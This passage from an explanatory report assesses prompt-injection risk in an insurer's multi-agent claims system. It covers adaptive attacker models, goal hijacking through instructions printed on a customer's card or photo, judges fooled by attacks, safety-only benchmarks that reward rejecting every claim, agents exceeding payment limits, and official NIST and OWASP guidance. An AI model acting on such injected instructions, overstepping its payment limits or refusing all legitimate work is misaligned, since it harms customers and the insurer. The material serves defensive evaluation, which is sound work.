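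The attacker's ability made a large difference. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. The formula for zero failures would put the upper bound at 3.7%, but when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it broke 13% of the scenarios with the same number of attempts. The calculation is correct, but a bound measured with one attacker doesn't apply to a better one. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests when attackers gain access to stronger models, even if its own chain hasn't changed.

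The attackers may also have improved as they went on. If every attempt had the same independent probability of success, the results after 150 attempts would imply 74% resistance after 320, but the observed figure was 66%. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since there were only 100 scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off Gemini's external defences and used harmless goals, such as recording a blood pressure reading, so that a model couldn't resist just by recognising a dangerous action. The success rates therefore don't predict how often an attacker could steal money from a complete product. But the insurer's coordinator also receives requests that look harmless, so their test is a better comparison than one in which the agent has to delete a computer's files.

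### What to ask of a study

The table below compares two results that the insurer might cite when it argues that its chain is safe.

| Question | No successes in 1,700 attacks on checkers | 87% resistance by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Which models, and how old? | The test targeted software checkers, not a model | A model from 2026 |
| Text or other content? | Page code, text in screenshots and accessibility data | Text returned by tools |
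| One agent or many? | One | One target, attacked by 16 agents |
| What access did the attacker have? | Control of the content that the checkers examined | Up to 150 attempts, with the target's output but not its reasoning |
| What counted as success? | The rule approved an unsafe action | The target called the chosen tool with almost exactly the right details |
| What useful work did the defence cost? | Not part of this test; separate tests completed 60 of 60 and 30 of 35 harmless tasks | Not measured |

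Neither result covers audio or instructions passed between agents. The insurer could cite the first as evidence that its checkers withstand known attacks on page content, and the second as evidence of how well one model resists a capable attacker. It can't multiply the two failure rates to get the failure rate of the whole chain, because the tests used different attacks and nobody has shown that the failures are independent.

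A researcher testing an attack may get a score after each attempt, while a customer attempting one usually learns only whether the insurer paid. A detailed rejection message could give the customer similar help, so the insurer should explain rejections without revealing which automated check failed.

Success rates also depend on who or what judges the results. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool the models that researchers use as judges. The insurer can avoid this problem by checking whether a payment arrived in the test account.

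Many studies can't answer the last question because, as Li and colleagues found, many agent benchmarks measure only safety. A coordinator that rejected every claim would get a perfect score on such a benchmark.

### What official guidance covers

In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten risks for AI agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and rogue agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which introduces the list, cites a named incident for six of the risks, but none for insecure communication or cascading failures, the two that concern agents affecting each other.

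TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the list's communication risk as unauthenticated or unprotected messages between agents. A company could address that risk by signing every message, but this wouldn't stop the false approval on the customer's printed card. The tester should therefore also treat the card as a case of goal hijacking, which the article defines as malicious content altering an agent's objectives. That definition is broad enough to include pictures and sound, though it doesn't mention them.

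The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance on agent security. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its existing security controls to AI, with separate guidance for single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). The plan mentions images only in connection with image generators, not as a way to attack an agent.

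NIST asked for evidence and advice in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that agents create new threats and that existing security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents also asked for practical guidance, so the insurer can't treat this work as a finished checklist.

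In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published more specific advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. Its ten voluntary practices include testing the monitoring systems themselves, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before restarting agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but companies that use such agents may apply them too.

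The document's definition of an agent isn't limited to text, and it includes systems with several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. But the document defines a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so it isn't a control incident by itself.

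At the insurer, a payment caused by an instruction in a photo would therefore fall outside this definition, but an agent that exceeded its payment limit without such an instruction could fall within it. Employees who discover a false payment often won't know which of these happened, so they should respond the same way to both and classify the incident after tracing the cause.
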